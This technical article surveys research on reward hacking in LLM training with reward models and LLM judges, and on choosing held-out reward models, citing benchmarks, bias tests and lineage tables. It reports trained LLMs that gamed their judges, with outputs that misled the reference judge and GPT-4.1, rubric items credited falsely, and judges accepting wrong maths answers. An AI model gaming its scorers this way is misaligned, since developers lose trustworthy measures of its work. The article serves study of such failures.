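The reward models in these experiments give scalar scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* repeats the design with models that write out a verdict on two short stories. To make the reference, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, the reference agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then relabelled about 21,800 separate pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges named the better story directly, and others reasoned in writing first.

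The researchers then used each judge to train LLMs to write stories. The LLM wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update raised the preferred story's probability relative to the other's. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the LLM wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the training judge and the reference compared stories from different points in the run. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

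The run mentioned earlier used a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters to train an LLM of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the LLM's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under the training judge and fell from 803 to 502 under the reference. The two scales have different zero points, so only the changes within each scale are meaningful. These changes imply that the later stories should beat the earlier ones about 72% of the time under the training judge but lose to them about 85% of the time under the reference.

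Training the judge helped at first. On the reference's scale, the LLM peaked at 803 with the trained judge and 542 with an off-the-shelf judge of the same kind. But at step 460, the run with the off-the-shelf judge was ahead, 542 to 502. Ten steps earlier it had been behind, 414 to 577, so a developer who compared one checkpoint from each run could have reported either winner. These swings also make the exact size of the 301-point fall from 803 to 502 doubtful. The fall was measured in a single run, starting from its highest rating, which was probably partly luck. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the trained one stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

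The paper cautions that the divergence doesn't show that people would find the later stories worse. The reference scorer was trained on votes on stories by human writers, and nobody measured whether its scores match readers' judgments of stories from an LLM late in training. The later stories could even have been better, and the reference scores wrong.

A high reference rating didn't guarantee quality either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect this repetition, though a person who read ten of the stories would have noticed it. A travel-planning agent that began every itinerary with the same walking tour could go unnoticed for the same reason, so developers should read the highest-scoring plans side by side.

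### Accurate judges that train badly

In the story experiments, picking the training judge that agreed most often with the reference on a fixed test was usually the wrong choice. Judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often than judges that only gave a verdict, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, LLMs trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak on the reference's scale, and in five of the eight the difference was larger than the statistical noise the researchers measured. LLMs trained by the judges that reasoned also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60.

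Training a judge for longer could also hurt the LLM trained with it. One judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time at an intermediate point in its training and 82.3% at the end, but the LLM trained with the intermediate version was better.

Part of the explanation is that the two tests use different texts. The fixed test uses stories written by people, while in training the judge evaluates stories from an LLM that changes in response to the judge's output. Two judges with the same error rate can also have different effects on an LLM, because one may make harmless mistakes on pairs of stories that are close in quality while the other consistently favours stories that use some trick.

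### When the training judge resembles the reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar comparison on general chat requests and got the opposite ranking. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open LLM from OpenAI, prompted to reason at length and score each response from 0 to 9. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained first to imitate the reference's written reasoning and then to predict its scores. Each judge supplied the reward for training LLMs of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference scored the trained LLMs' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

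When the training judge didn't reason, most of the LLMs eventually got its maximum score of 9, but their reference scores rose for a while and then dropped. This happened with every size of judge. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, and a KL penalty didn't prevent the drop.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score rose along with the training reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The LLMs earned their high scores with outputs that misled the reference judge, so a developer who looked only at the two scores would have mistaken this for the successful run. Some of these outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training.

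Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this kind of active manipulation, but an LLM with 8 billion parameters was strong enough. This is also the worst case for a held-out check, because the judge not used in training approved of what the check is meant to catch. Both misled judges come from OpenAI. A judge from another company or a scalar reward model might have done better, but neither is safe to assume. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs, which a developer can do for any agent whose score suddenly jumps.

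Agreement on a fixed test again did not predict the results of training. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but penalizes a near miss between two scores less than a wide one. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, but used scoring criteria written by the reference, reached 0.897, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 0.893. Reference scores fell for LLMs trained on the first judge and rose for LLMs trained on the second.

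Training the judges to imitate the reference's reasoning seems to have mattered. Reasoning judges trained without that stage still reached an alpha of 0.85 to 0.86, but the reference gave low scores to the LLMs they trained. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens (word fragments) before scoring trained worse LLMs than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 trained the LLMs that the reference scored highest.

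Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision makes a better judge. A less favorable explanation is that a judge trained to copy the reference's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an LLM that learns to mislead the copy also learns to mislead the reference. Since the LLMs did produce misleading outputs, this probably accounts for much of the late rise.

Shared preferences between the training judge and the reference would also help reconcile the two studies. In the story experiments, the reference gave verdicts without reasoning, and training judges that did the same produced higher reference scores. In the chat experiments, the reference reasoned, and the training judges that also reasoned did. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises the possibility that shared preferences explain part of its result. When a different LLM judge compared the best stories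 from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts, those from verdict-only training won on 42, which is no clear advantage. That judge came from the same Qwen3 family, so this was a weak test of independence.

The studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, it gives developers a reason to choose a different kind of scorer for held-out evaluation than the one used in training. If a reasoning LLM judge supplied the reward, a scalar reward model trained on human choices is a better held-out scorer than another such judge, even if that judge is more accurate on benchmarks.

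### Error in the scoring criteria

Scorers can also share an error because they have the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. An LLM judge marked each item as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Each stronger judge agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

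In one set of runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones. The training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the items the LLM had newly received credit for were rejected by all three panel judges. Weighted by the items' importance, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress between checkpoints was false.

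With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of items, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, supported the panel's verdict. The scores of the LLM trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while those of the LLM trained with the stronger judge were still improving at the end.

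The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a two-part item when the answer covered only one part. For example, a judge of travel plans would make this mistake if a user asked for a step-free hotel near a metro station and the judge gave full credit to a plan that met only the metro requirement. A better judge makes this error less often, but a second judge may well make it on the same items.

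Even with the stronger training judge, it was unclear whether the answers had improved. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained LLM's answers, but judges without it preferred the original LLM's. The trained LLM covered more of the listed items, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded covering the listed items and did little to discourage padding or false claims. Three judges from three different companies can all overrate such answers if they use the same incomplete rubric.

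If an agent is trained on a rubric, the held-out scorer shouldn't receive that rubric. A scalar reward model has an advantage here because it can't receive one. But rubric items that reward including particular content tend to go with longer answers, so a reward model that favors length could still give padded answers high scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second scorer. They had the LLM write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was hidden. A shrinking drop suggests that the LLM has absorbed the rubric's criteria. This measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within runs) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But because the panel's score is based on the rubric, the measure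 would probably miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

### Checking against an answer key

In all of these experiments, the reference might be the scorer that was wrong. Maths problems avoid this because an answer key can replace the reference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small LLMs on maths problems with rewards from LLM judges. One with 1.5 billion parameters showed no real gain in accuracy on new problems. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, with the same number of training steps, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The LLM could therefore have learned more, and the judges' mistakes are the most likely reason it didn't.

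Once training had levelled off, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. The strongest judge accepted one answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

The result is less clear for smaller models. An LLM with 0.5 billion parameters did not detectably improve with either source of reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges. The answer-key runs also used only two random seeds for each model.

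### From single answers to agent plans

Together, the experiments show that a second score can diverge from the training reward, and that it can reveal this while the training reward is still rising. They provide much weaker evidence about how often the second score is right. When the reference scorer is a model, the gap between its scores and the training scorer's measures how much two models disagree. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. They add that human labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose a response that only appears to do what they asked.

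The tasks are also simpler than planning. The LLMs wrote stories, answered questions or solved maths problems, usually in a single response that contained everything the scorer needed. An agent's plan depends on tool results, which the agent could invent to raise its score. None of these experiments measures how often agents do this, or whether a reward model trained on chat would penalize it.

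## How well public reward models match people, and how often they err together

Most developers who want a held-out reward model will pick one that anyone can download. A good choice matches people's preferences and makes few of the same errors as the scorer used in training. Benchmarks provide plenty of evidence about how well reward models match people. There is less evidence about shared errors, and much of it comes from tracing what the models learned from.

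### What the benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks test whether a reward model agrees with people's votes, and others test whether it can pick a correct answer. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), by Frick, Li and colleagues, does both but keeps the results separate. Its human-preference test uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed LLMs. The votes cover 20 LLMs. Its correctness test has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled answers that software can mark right or wrong.

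RewardBench 2, the test suite by Malik and colleagues, measures only correctness. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, so few reward models will have seen them in training. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be wider than the spread among the right answers.

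RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content, such as one changed word that makes a sentence false, when the responses also vary in style.

A reward model can be good at picking correct answers but bad at predicting people's votes. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2, which put it among the leaders in mid-2025. But Liu and colleagues report in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper that it matches only 52.3% of the votes in PPE, barely above chance. For travel plans, skill at picking correct answers would help a reward model detect that a museum is in the wrong city, while skill at predicting votes would help it predict which itinerary a couple would choose.

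The precise-instruction scores are probably the most relevant to plans, since users set conditions such as a budget or a limit of one museum a day, but they are also among the lowest. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model identifies the one response out of four that follows the instruction in 66.3% of cases, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B does so in 37.2%. Guessing would be right in 25%. Developers should check such conditions with a script wherever possible and use the reward model for matters of taste.

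### Agreement with human votes

On PPE's human-preference test, the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model matches 62.1% of votes, and its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, matches 77.3%. An experimental version trained on additional pairs reaches 79.8%. In the same table, GPT-4o scores 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, so a small reward model from 2025 beat much larger LLM judges from 2024. More recent LLMs may have closed the gap.

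The size of the improvement is a little surprising, because the other six models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 26 million pairs did much worse. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%, and the one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.1%. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 1.1 points in the Qwen series, while going from 3 to 8 billion added 8.2 points in the Llama series.

To keep leaked test data from producing such a jump, the researchers removed any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched for shorter matches and found no real contamination. The model also leads the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published, so its strength isn't confined to PPE.

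Disagreement among people limits how much higher these scores can go. If Chatbot Arena's voters agree with each other about as often as the experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues did (81%), a score of 79.8% leaves little room for improvement.

### From single answers to rankings

A developer comparing two agents doesn't need every verdict to be right. The reward model only has to rank the agents correctly over many tasks, and pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to this. Frick and colleagues also compared each evaluator's ranking of the 20 LLMs with the ranking that people's votes produced. These are some of their results on hard prompts:

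| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman's rho for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Baseline that judges by length | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

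The Skywork model at the bottom of the table picked the winner less often than a baseline that judges by length, yet it ranked the LLMs almost exactly as people did. Its mistakes were probably spread fairly evenly across all 20 LLMs and cancelled out. The baseline's mistakes consistently favoured the same wordy LLMs, so more comparisons wouldn't have improved its ranking.

This is encouraging for held-out evaluation, although ranking 20 LLMs is easier than comparing two versions of one agent. The LLMs probably differ more in quality, and as far as anyone knows, their developers hadn't optimised them against a scorer closely related to the one used to rank them.

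The same model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, was a poor choice for training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 votes on the results. The copy trained with the Skywork model was rated 1173, about the same as the original Llama's 1178, while the copy trained with Athene-RM-70B was rated 1216. Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best, and the rank correlations in the table barely predicted them.

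Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be a suitable metric for choosing a reward model for training, and rank correlation for choosing one for evaluation. Most leaderboards report accuracy, so a developer who picks the top model may get one that works well for training but is mediocre as a held-out evaluator.

### Length and style

The length baseline came within 2.6 points of the first 8B Skywork model at predicting votes on hard prompts. It averaged 46% on PPE's correctness test, and only 31% on programming problems. People therefore tended to vote for longer answers, even though these were, if anything, less likely to be correct.

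A developer can run the same baseline on the agents' plans by counting words. If the reward model picks the longer itinerary on 90% of tasks, its win rate provides little information beyond the word counts.

RM-Bench measures the effect of style more directly. At its normal level, the right and wrong responses have the same style, and at its hard level, the wrong response has the better style. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

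| Reward model | Same style | Wrong response has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

All six models lose accuracy when style favors the worse response, and the older four drop to around chance or below. If an agent had learned to put weak itineraries under attractive headings, several of these models would probably overrate the same plans. The newest Skywork models are much less affected by style, but even the best loses 8.5 points.

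Reward models may still differ in which styles they score highly. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared how two of them score texts that differ in one trait. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 gave lower scores to confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher scores to both. If the difference is real, using both models would expose an agent that had learned to sound confident. But the test used only two pairs of texts for each of these traits, so the difference could come from the particular texts. Fifty pairs of plans that differ only in formatting would be a better test, and a script could make them in minutes.

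### Social bias

Tests of social bias show whether reward models err in the same direction, because researchers can measure a bias without asking people which response is better. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and most of the rest were LLMs whose probabilities can serve as scores.

In one test, 16 reward models scored pairs of sentence continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Twelve models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite of either. Of the five models the researchers studied in depth, ArmoRM had the strongest gender effect and scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about 67% of pairs.

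Another test changed only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65%, and ArmoRM scored neither version consistently higher. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, six tended to score the male version higher, four the female version, and six neither.

In terms of the U + S + E example, the gender stereotypes belong mostly to S, the error that scorers share, and the pronoun preferences belong mostly to E. Comparing one reward model with a second would often reveal a pronoun preference in the first, but the second would usually have the same stereotype.

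A single score for overall bias can hide biases that offset each other. The Skywork model's overall stereotype score was close to zero because it favoured gender and occupational stereotypes and avoided racial and religious ones. High scores on the original RewardBench were not associated with weaker gender stereotyping.

These biases affect a comparison of two agents' plans only if the plans differ in a feature that the reward model is biased about. Two Lisbon itineraries for the same couple will rarely differ in their pronouns. But if one agent sends a group of women to a spa and the other sends them to a football match, a reward model that favours stereotypes may prefer the spa because it fits the stereotype.

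The wording of the request also changed the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, 9% to 32% of the verdicts in the pronoun test changed, depending on the model. The Skywork model preferred the male version in about 73% of pairs without the instruction and 61% with it.

InternLM2-7B-Reward changed even more. It scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs when given no instruction, but scored the coherent sentence higher about 87% of the time when given one. A developer should therefore try a few wordings of the request on old plans, choose one before the new agent is ready, and report how much the results varied between wordings.

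### Average and individual preferences

A reward model trained on pooled votes learns what people prefer on average. Suppose 60% of people who ask for four days in Lisbon would choose a packed itinerary over a relaxed one. The Bradley-Terry model scores the packed itinerary higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for everyone who makes that request. Even a perfectly fitted model would give the higher score to the plan that 40% of these travellers like less.

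Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model may favour some kinds of response over others. Their annotators judged each pair against a list of desired qualities, which made the labels more consistent but may have left out minority preferences. The team classified about 75% of the pairs as objective. Questions about facts and programming make up 73% of the data and planning only 0.62%, so the models were trained mainly on requests where people's tastes matter less than they do in planning a holiday.

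A second reward model doesn't solve this problem if it also learned from pooled votes. Both will give higher scores to the packed itinerary, and their agreement doesn't show which plan suits the couple who wanted to relax. The simplest remedy is to include the couple's preferences in the request, since the score depends on the request as well as the plan. If the request says that they hate rushing, a good reward model should score the slower itinerary higher. Many models follow precise instructions poorly, so it would be wise to check whether adding or removing that sentence changes which plan scores higher.

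### Models with common ancestors

Public reward models are less varied than their names suggest. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Their account and the model descriptions by Ghazaryan and Dönmez make it possible to trace six common choices:

| Reward model | Base model | Preference data |
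|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80,000 Skywork pairs |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | The Skywork pairs, with added ratings from GPT-4o |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 million pairs, starting from the Skywork pairs |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama-3 8B | Preference 700K, a mixture of eight sources |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT | Over 2.4 million unpublished pairs, some labelled by people and some made by AI |
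| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral-7B | UltraInteract, UltraFeedback and UltraSafety |

The first three share both a base-model family and some data. If a developer trained an agent with INF-ORM and checked it with a Skywork model, the two reward models would differ in company and size but would have learned from largely the same comparisons.

ArmoRM looks more separate from Skywork-Reward-V2, but the Skywork team also used Preference 700K in the first stage of its data collection. The team drew on more than 40 public datasets in all. This breadth makes its models accurate, but they probably share some data with most other public reward models, which makes them harder to use as held-out evaluators.

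InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B do not share a base model with the others. InternLM's preference data is unpublished, so overlap with the agent's training reward is less likely but cannot be ruled out.

### Labels from LLMs

A reward model learns to predict the labels it is trained on. If an LLM supplied some of those labels, the reward model partly learns to predict that LLM's judgments, and will tend to agree with the LLM when it later acts as a judge.

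Suppose people choose a padded itinerary over a concise one 45% of the time, while an LLM judge chooses it 90% of the time. If a share q of the labels comes from the judge, the padded itinerary wins 0.45 + 0.45q of the comparisons in the training data, which passes 50% when q is just over 11%. A reward model that fits the data well would then score the padded itinerary higher, even though people supplied nearly nine-tenths of the labels and chose the concise one more often. A developer who saw the reward model agree with the LLM judge might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

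LLM labels are common in practice. In the INF-ORM data, GPT-4o rated how much better the chosen response was, without changing which response was chosen. Training then gave more weight to pairs with a large difference. Eurus-RM-7B's training data included UltraFeedback, which LLMs labelled.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used a first stage of about a million pairs, which included all those with original human labels. Most of the 26 million pairs come from a second stage with no human labelling, in which an earlier reward model checked each existing label. If the model agreed with the label, the pair could stay unchanged. If it disagreed, a group of LLMs decided on the label, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This procedure can preserve the earlier model's errors, because a wrong label that the model agrees with can stay without review by the LLMs.

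Their experiments suggest that human labels were worth collecting. Filtering the data with LLM labels alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points, and labels from people with guidelines, search engines and LLM assistants raised it by 3.2. The best human labels were therefore made with some help from LLMs, although the annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

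Some benchmark labels come from LLMs. For the factual part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two LLMs judge whether each response was accurate and kept only the responses on which they agreed, with spot checks by people. A reward model could therefore gain points there by making the same factual mistakes as the LLMs.

If an LLM judge supplied an agent's training reward, the share of human labels in a held-out reward model's training data matters more than whether its maker calls it a reward model. A scalar model trained entirely on one LLM's choices would do little more than reproduce that LLM's judgments with less compute.

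### Counting shared errors

A developer can measure shared error directly with a few hundred pairs of plans that people have compared. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of pairs that two reward models get wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding e₁ and e₂ therefore counts each disagreement once and each joint error twice, so

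share that both get wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − D) / 2.

For example, one model gets 60 of 200 pairs wrong, the other gets 70 wrong, and they disagree on 70. Both are then wrong on 30 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 21.

The formula also helps interpret the disagreement rates from the steering experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues. UltraRM disagreed with one Skywork model on 31.0% of response pairs and with the other on 40.3%. Since the share of joint errors can't be negative, the two models' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, D. So in the second comparison, at least one model must have been wrong on at least a fifth of the pairs, whatever people would have preferred.

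Disagreement rates alone are not enough to calculate how often both models were wrong, because that also depends on each model's accuracy. If each model matched people on 65% of pairs, a typical figure for public reward models on PPE, independent errors would make them disagree on 45.5%. Both observed rates are lower, which would mean that the errors overlapped more often than chance. Both models would be wrong on about 19.5% of pairs in the first case and 14.9% in the second, compared with 12.3% for independent errors.

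The first-generation Skywork model disagreed less with UltraRM than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did. Two reward models from the same company, with some of the same training data, can therefore differ considerably in how closely they agree with a third. Measuring how closely each model agrees with the training scorer is better than inferring it from the models' names.

Noisy human labels can make reward models appear to share more errors than they do. Suppose two models always pick the plan that most people prefer, but only one person labelled each pair, and 20% of those labels go against the majority. Both models will appear to be wrong on the same 20% of pairs, so their errors will look perfectly correlated. Having three or five people label each pair and using the majority label reduces this problem.

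### What a new base model or new data removes

Developers often hear that a held-out reward model should have a different base model and different training data from the scorer used in training. Three Skywork models make it possible to look at each change separately. The accuracies come from Liu and colleagues:

| Base model | Training data | PPE votes | RM-Bench, wrong response has better style |
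|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80,000 pairs | 62.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 million pairs | 77.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 million pairs | 70.6% | 70.1% |

Training the same base model on new data raised accuracy when style was misleading by 37 points, while switching from Llama to Qwen on the same data lowered it by 16 points. A preference for style therefore seems to come largely from a reward model's training comparisons, and changing the data is a better way to remove it than changing the base model, provided the new labels don't reward style too. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers also changed their training settings between generations, and two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes.

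A new base model removes errors that come from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that such errors exist, since reward models built on the same pretrained copy agreed more than those built on different copies. In bias tests, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but the link disappeared among models in the same base-model family. They conclude that the family predicts these biases better than the benchmark score does.

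Reward models can differ even when they share preference data and a base model family. INF-ORM was trained on the Skywork pairs and has a base model from the same family as the Skywork model's, but it had no clear preference for male pronouns, whereas the Skywork model had a strong one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez think such preferences depend largely on the individual training run. INF-ORM's much larger size and its use of GPT-4o's ratings may also explain part of the difference.

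Gender and occupational stereotypes seem to persist across different base models and training data, since most of the 16 dedicated reward models had them. The stereotypes may come from the human writing that all base models learn from, or from preferences that raters in different datasets share. A bias toward longer answers could persist for either reason. A developer needs a different kind of check to catch errors like these, such as comparing plans of similar length or having people look up the facts.

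Training and evaluation call for different choices of reward model, which makes it easier to use a different base model for each. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model used for training should come from the same lineage as the LLM it trains, or the results can be much worse. A developer training a Qwen agent therefore has good reason to train with a Qwen-based reward model, which leaves the Llama, Mistral and InternLM families for the held-out check.

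The reward model that shares the fewest errors with the others may not be the most accurate. Suppose people prefer the new agent's plan on 60% of tasks, and the reward models' mistakes favour neither agent. A model that matches people 77.3% of the time would give the new agent a win rate of about 55.5%, and one that matches them 62.1% of the time would give about 52.4%. To distinguish these win rates from 50%, the developer would need roughly 320 tasks with the first model and 1,600 with the second. Scoring the extra plans costs little, though running the agents to produce them may not. The less accurate model can still be the better choice if it shares fewer errors, because adding tasks can't remove shared error.

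That argument holds only if the less accurate model's mistakes favour neither agent. InternLM2-7B-Reward is among the most separate models in the lineage table, but its ranking of the 20 LLMs in PPE matched people's ranking less closely than the first-generation Skywork models' rankings did. Before relying on it, a developer could check whether it ranks several older agents in the same order that people already have.

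## Tests on labelled agent trajectories

Benchmarks for public reward models mostly use single chat responses. An agent's run is longer and mixes messages with tool calls, results and errors, so a reward model that does well on chat may do badly on agent runs. Plan-RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests scalar reward models, generative reward models and LLM judges on such runs. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two trajectories for the same request with the same tools, and one is labelled as better.

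### Ordinary mistakes and near misses

| Task family | Pairs | What the better run does |
|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the task, keeps up with changed constraints and avoids repeated calls |
| Error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes its approach |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Answers directly or admits a limit, without inventing a tool |
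| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests in time and doesn't refuse harmless ones |

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues had several LLMs attempt each task repeatedly with different prompts and settings, which produced both good runs and natural mistakes. They deliberately altered the other runs, for example by using a script to drop the user's budget, put an error in a sum or repeat a failed call.

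An LLM made subtler changes by editing the agent's messages in one of the best runs and leaving every tool call and result unchanged. In a travel task, an edited message might recommend the Saturday train after the user had moved the trip to Sunday. The edited run is as well written as the original, so an evaluator can reject it only by noticing that the train is on the wrong day.

The average lengths of the better and worse runs are also within roughly 5% of each other in every group except safety refusals, so a bias toward longer text should have little effect on most of the benchmark. It could still greatly distort the result when a developer compares a terse old agent with a wordy new one.

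### Labels from LLMs

LLMs also made the labels. Three judges scored each run from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its task family, and the median became the run's score. Runs on which the judges differed by two points or more went through a second review, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that remained unclear. They then paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, had a judge compare each pair directly, and kept the pair only if the judge's verdict matched the scores. They list only two LLMs for this work, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one model may have supplied two of the three scores.

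Two human annotators also judged 291 of the pairs. Their kappas were 0.71 for complex planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for irrelevant or missing tools, and 0.86 for safety refusals. If chance agreement was 50%, they agreed on about 86% of the planning pairs and 93% of the refusal pairs.

These figures measure how well the annotators agreed with each other, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators picked the benchmark's labelled winner. An evaluator's accuracy on Plan-RewardBench therefore measures its agreement with LLM-made labels, and its agreement with people could be higher or lower.

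LLM-made labels could favour LLM judges, because the judges under test appear to have received instructions based on the same rubrics as the labelling LLMs, while a scalar reward model can't take instructions. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15 and then has the agent solve an equation with the total. Two runs both give correct answers, but one adds the three numbers a second time. Under the rubric, this is a redundant call and lowers the score from 5 to 4. A person who saw only the answers would have no reason to prefer either run, and a reward model trained on people's choices is unlikely to have learned this rule.

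GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are close relatives of the labelling models, so they should benefit most if the labels favoured particular LLMs. They got the two highest scores on irrelevant or missing tools, 69.7% and 75.6%, but both scored below 50% on the hardest multi-turn planning pairs, so any advantage does not extend to all the tests. Qwen-Plus, the judge with the highest average, was one of the LLMs that generated the runs. This could have raised its score if it recognised its own good runs, or lowered it if it favoured its own bad ones.

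Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use the labels. They sampled four runs per task from one agent on BFCL, a test of tool use with its own scoring program, and had different evaluators pick the run to submit. Picking at random scored 49.3%, and always picking the best run would have scored 61.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 52.1% and Qwen-Plus 55.1%, which are 23% and 48% of the possible gain over random picking. Qwen-Plus's lead over this small reward model therefore seems real, at least for tool calls. The experiment didn't include INF-ORM, the largest scalar model in the benchmark.

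### Scores and sampling error

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. The average in this table gives equal weight to seven groups, four of which are kinds of planning task:

| Evaluator | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361 pairs) | Safety refusal (51 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 69.96% | 68.77% | 73.75% | 55.88% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.21% | 65.03% | 69.78% | 58.53% |
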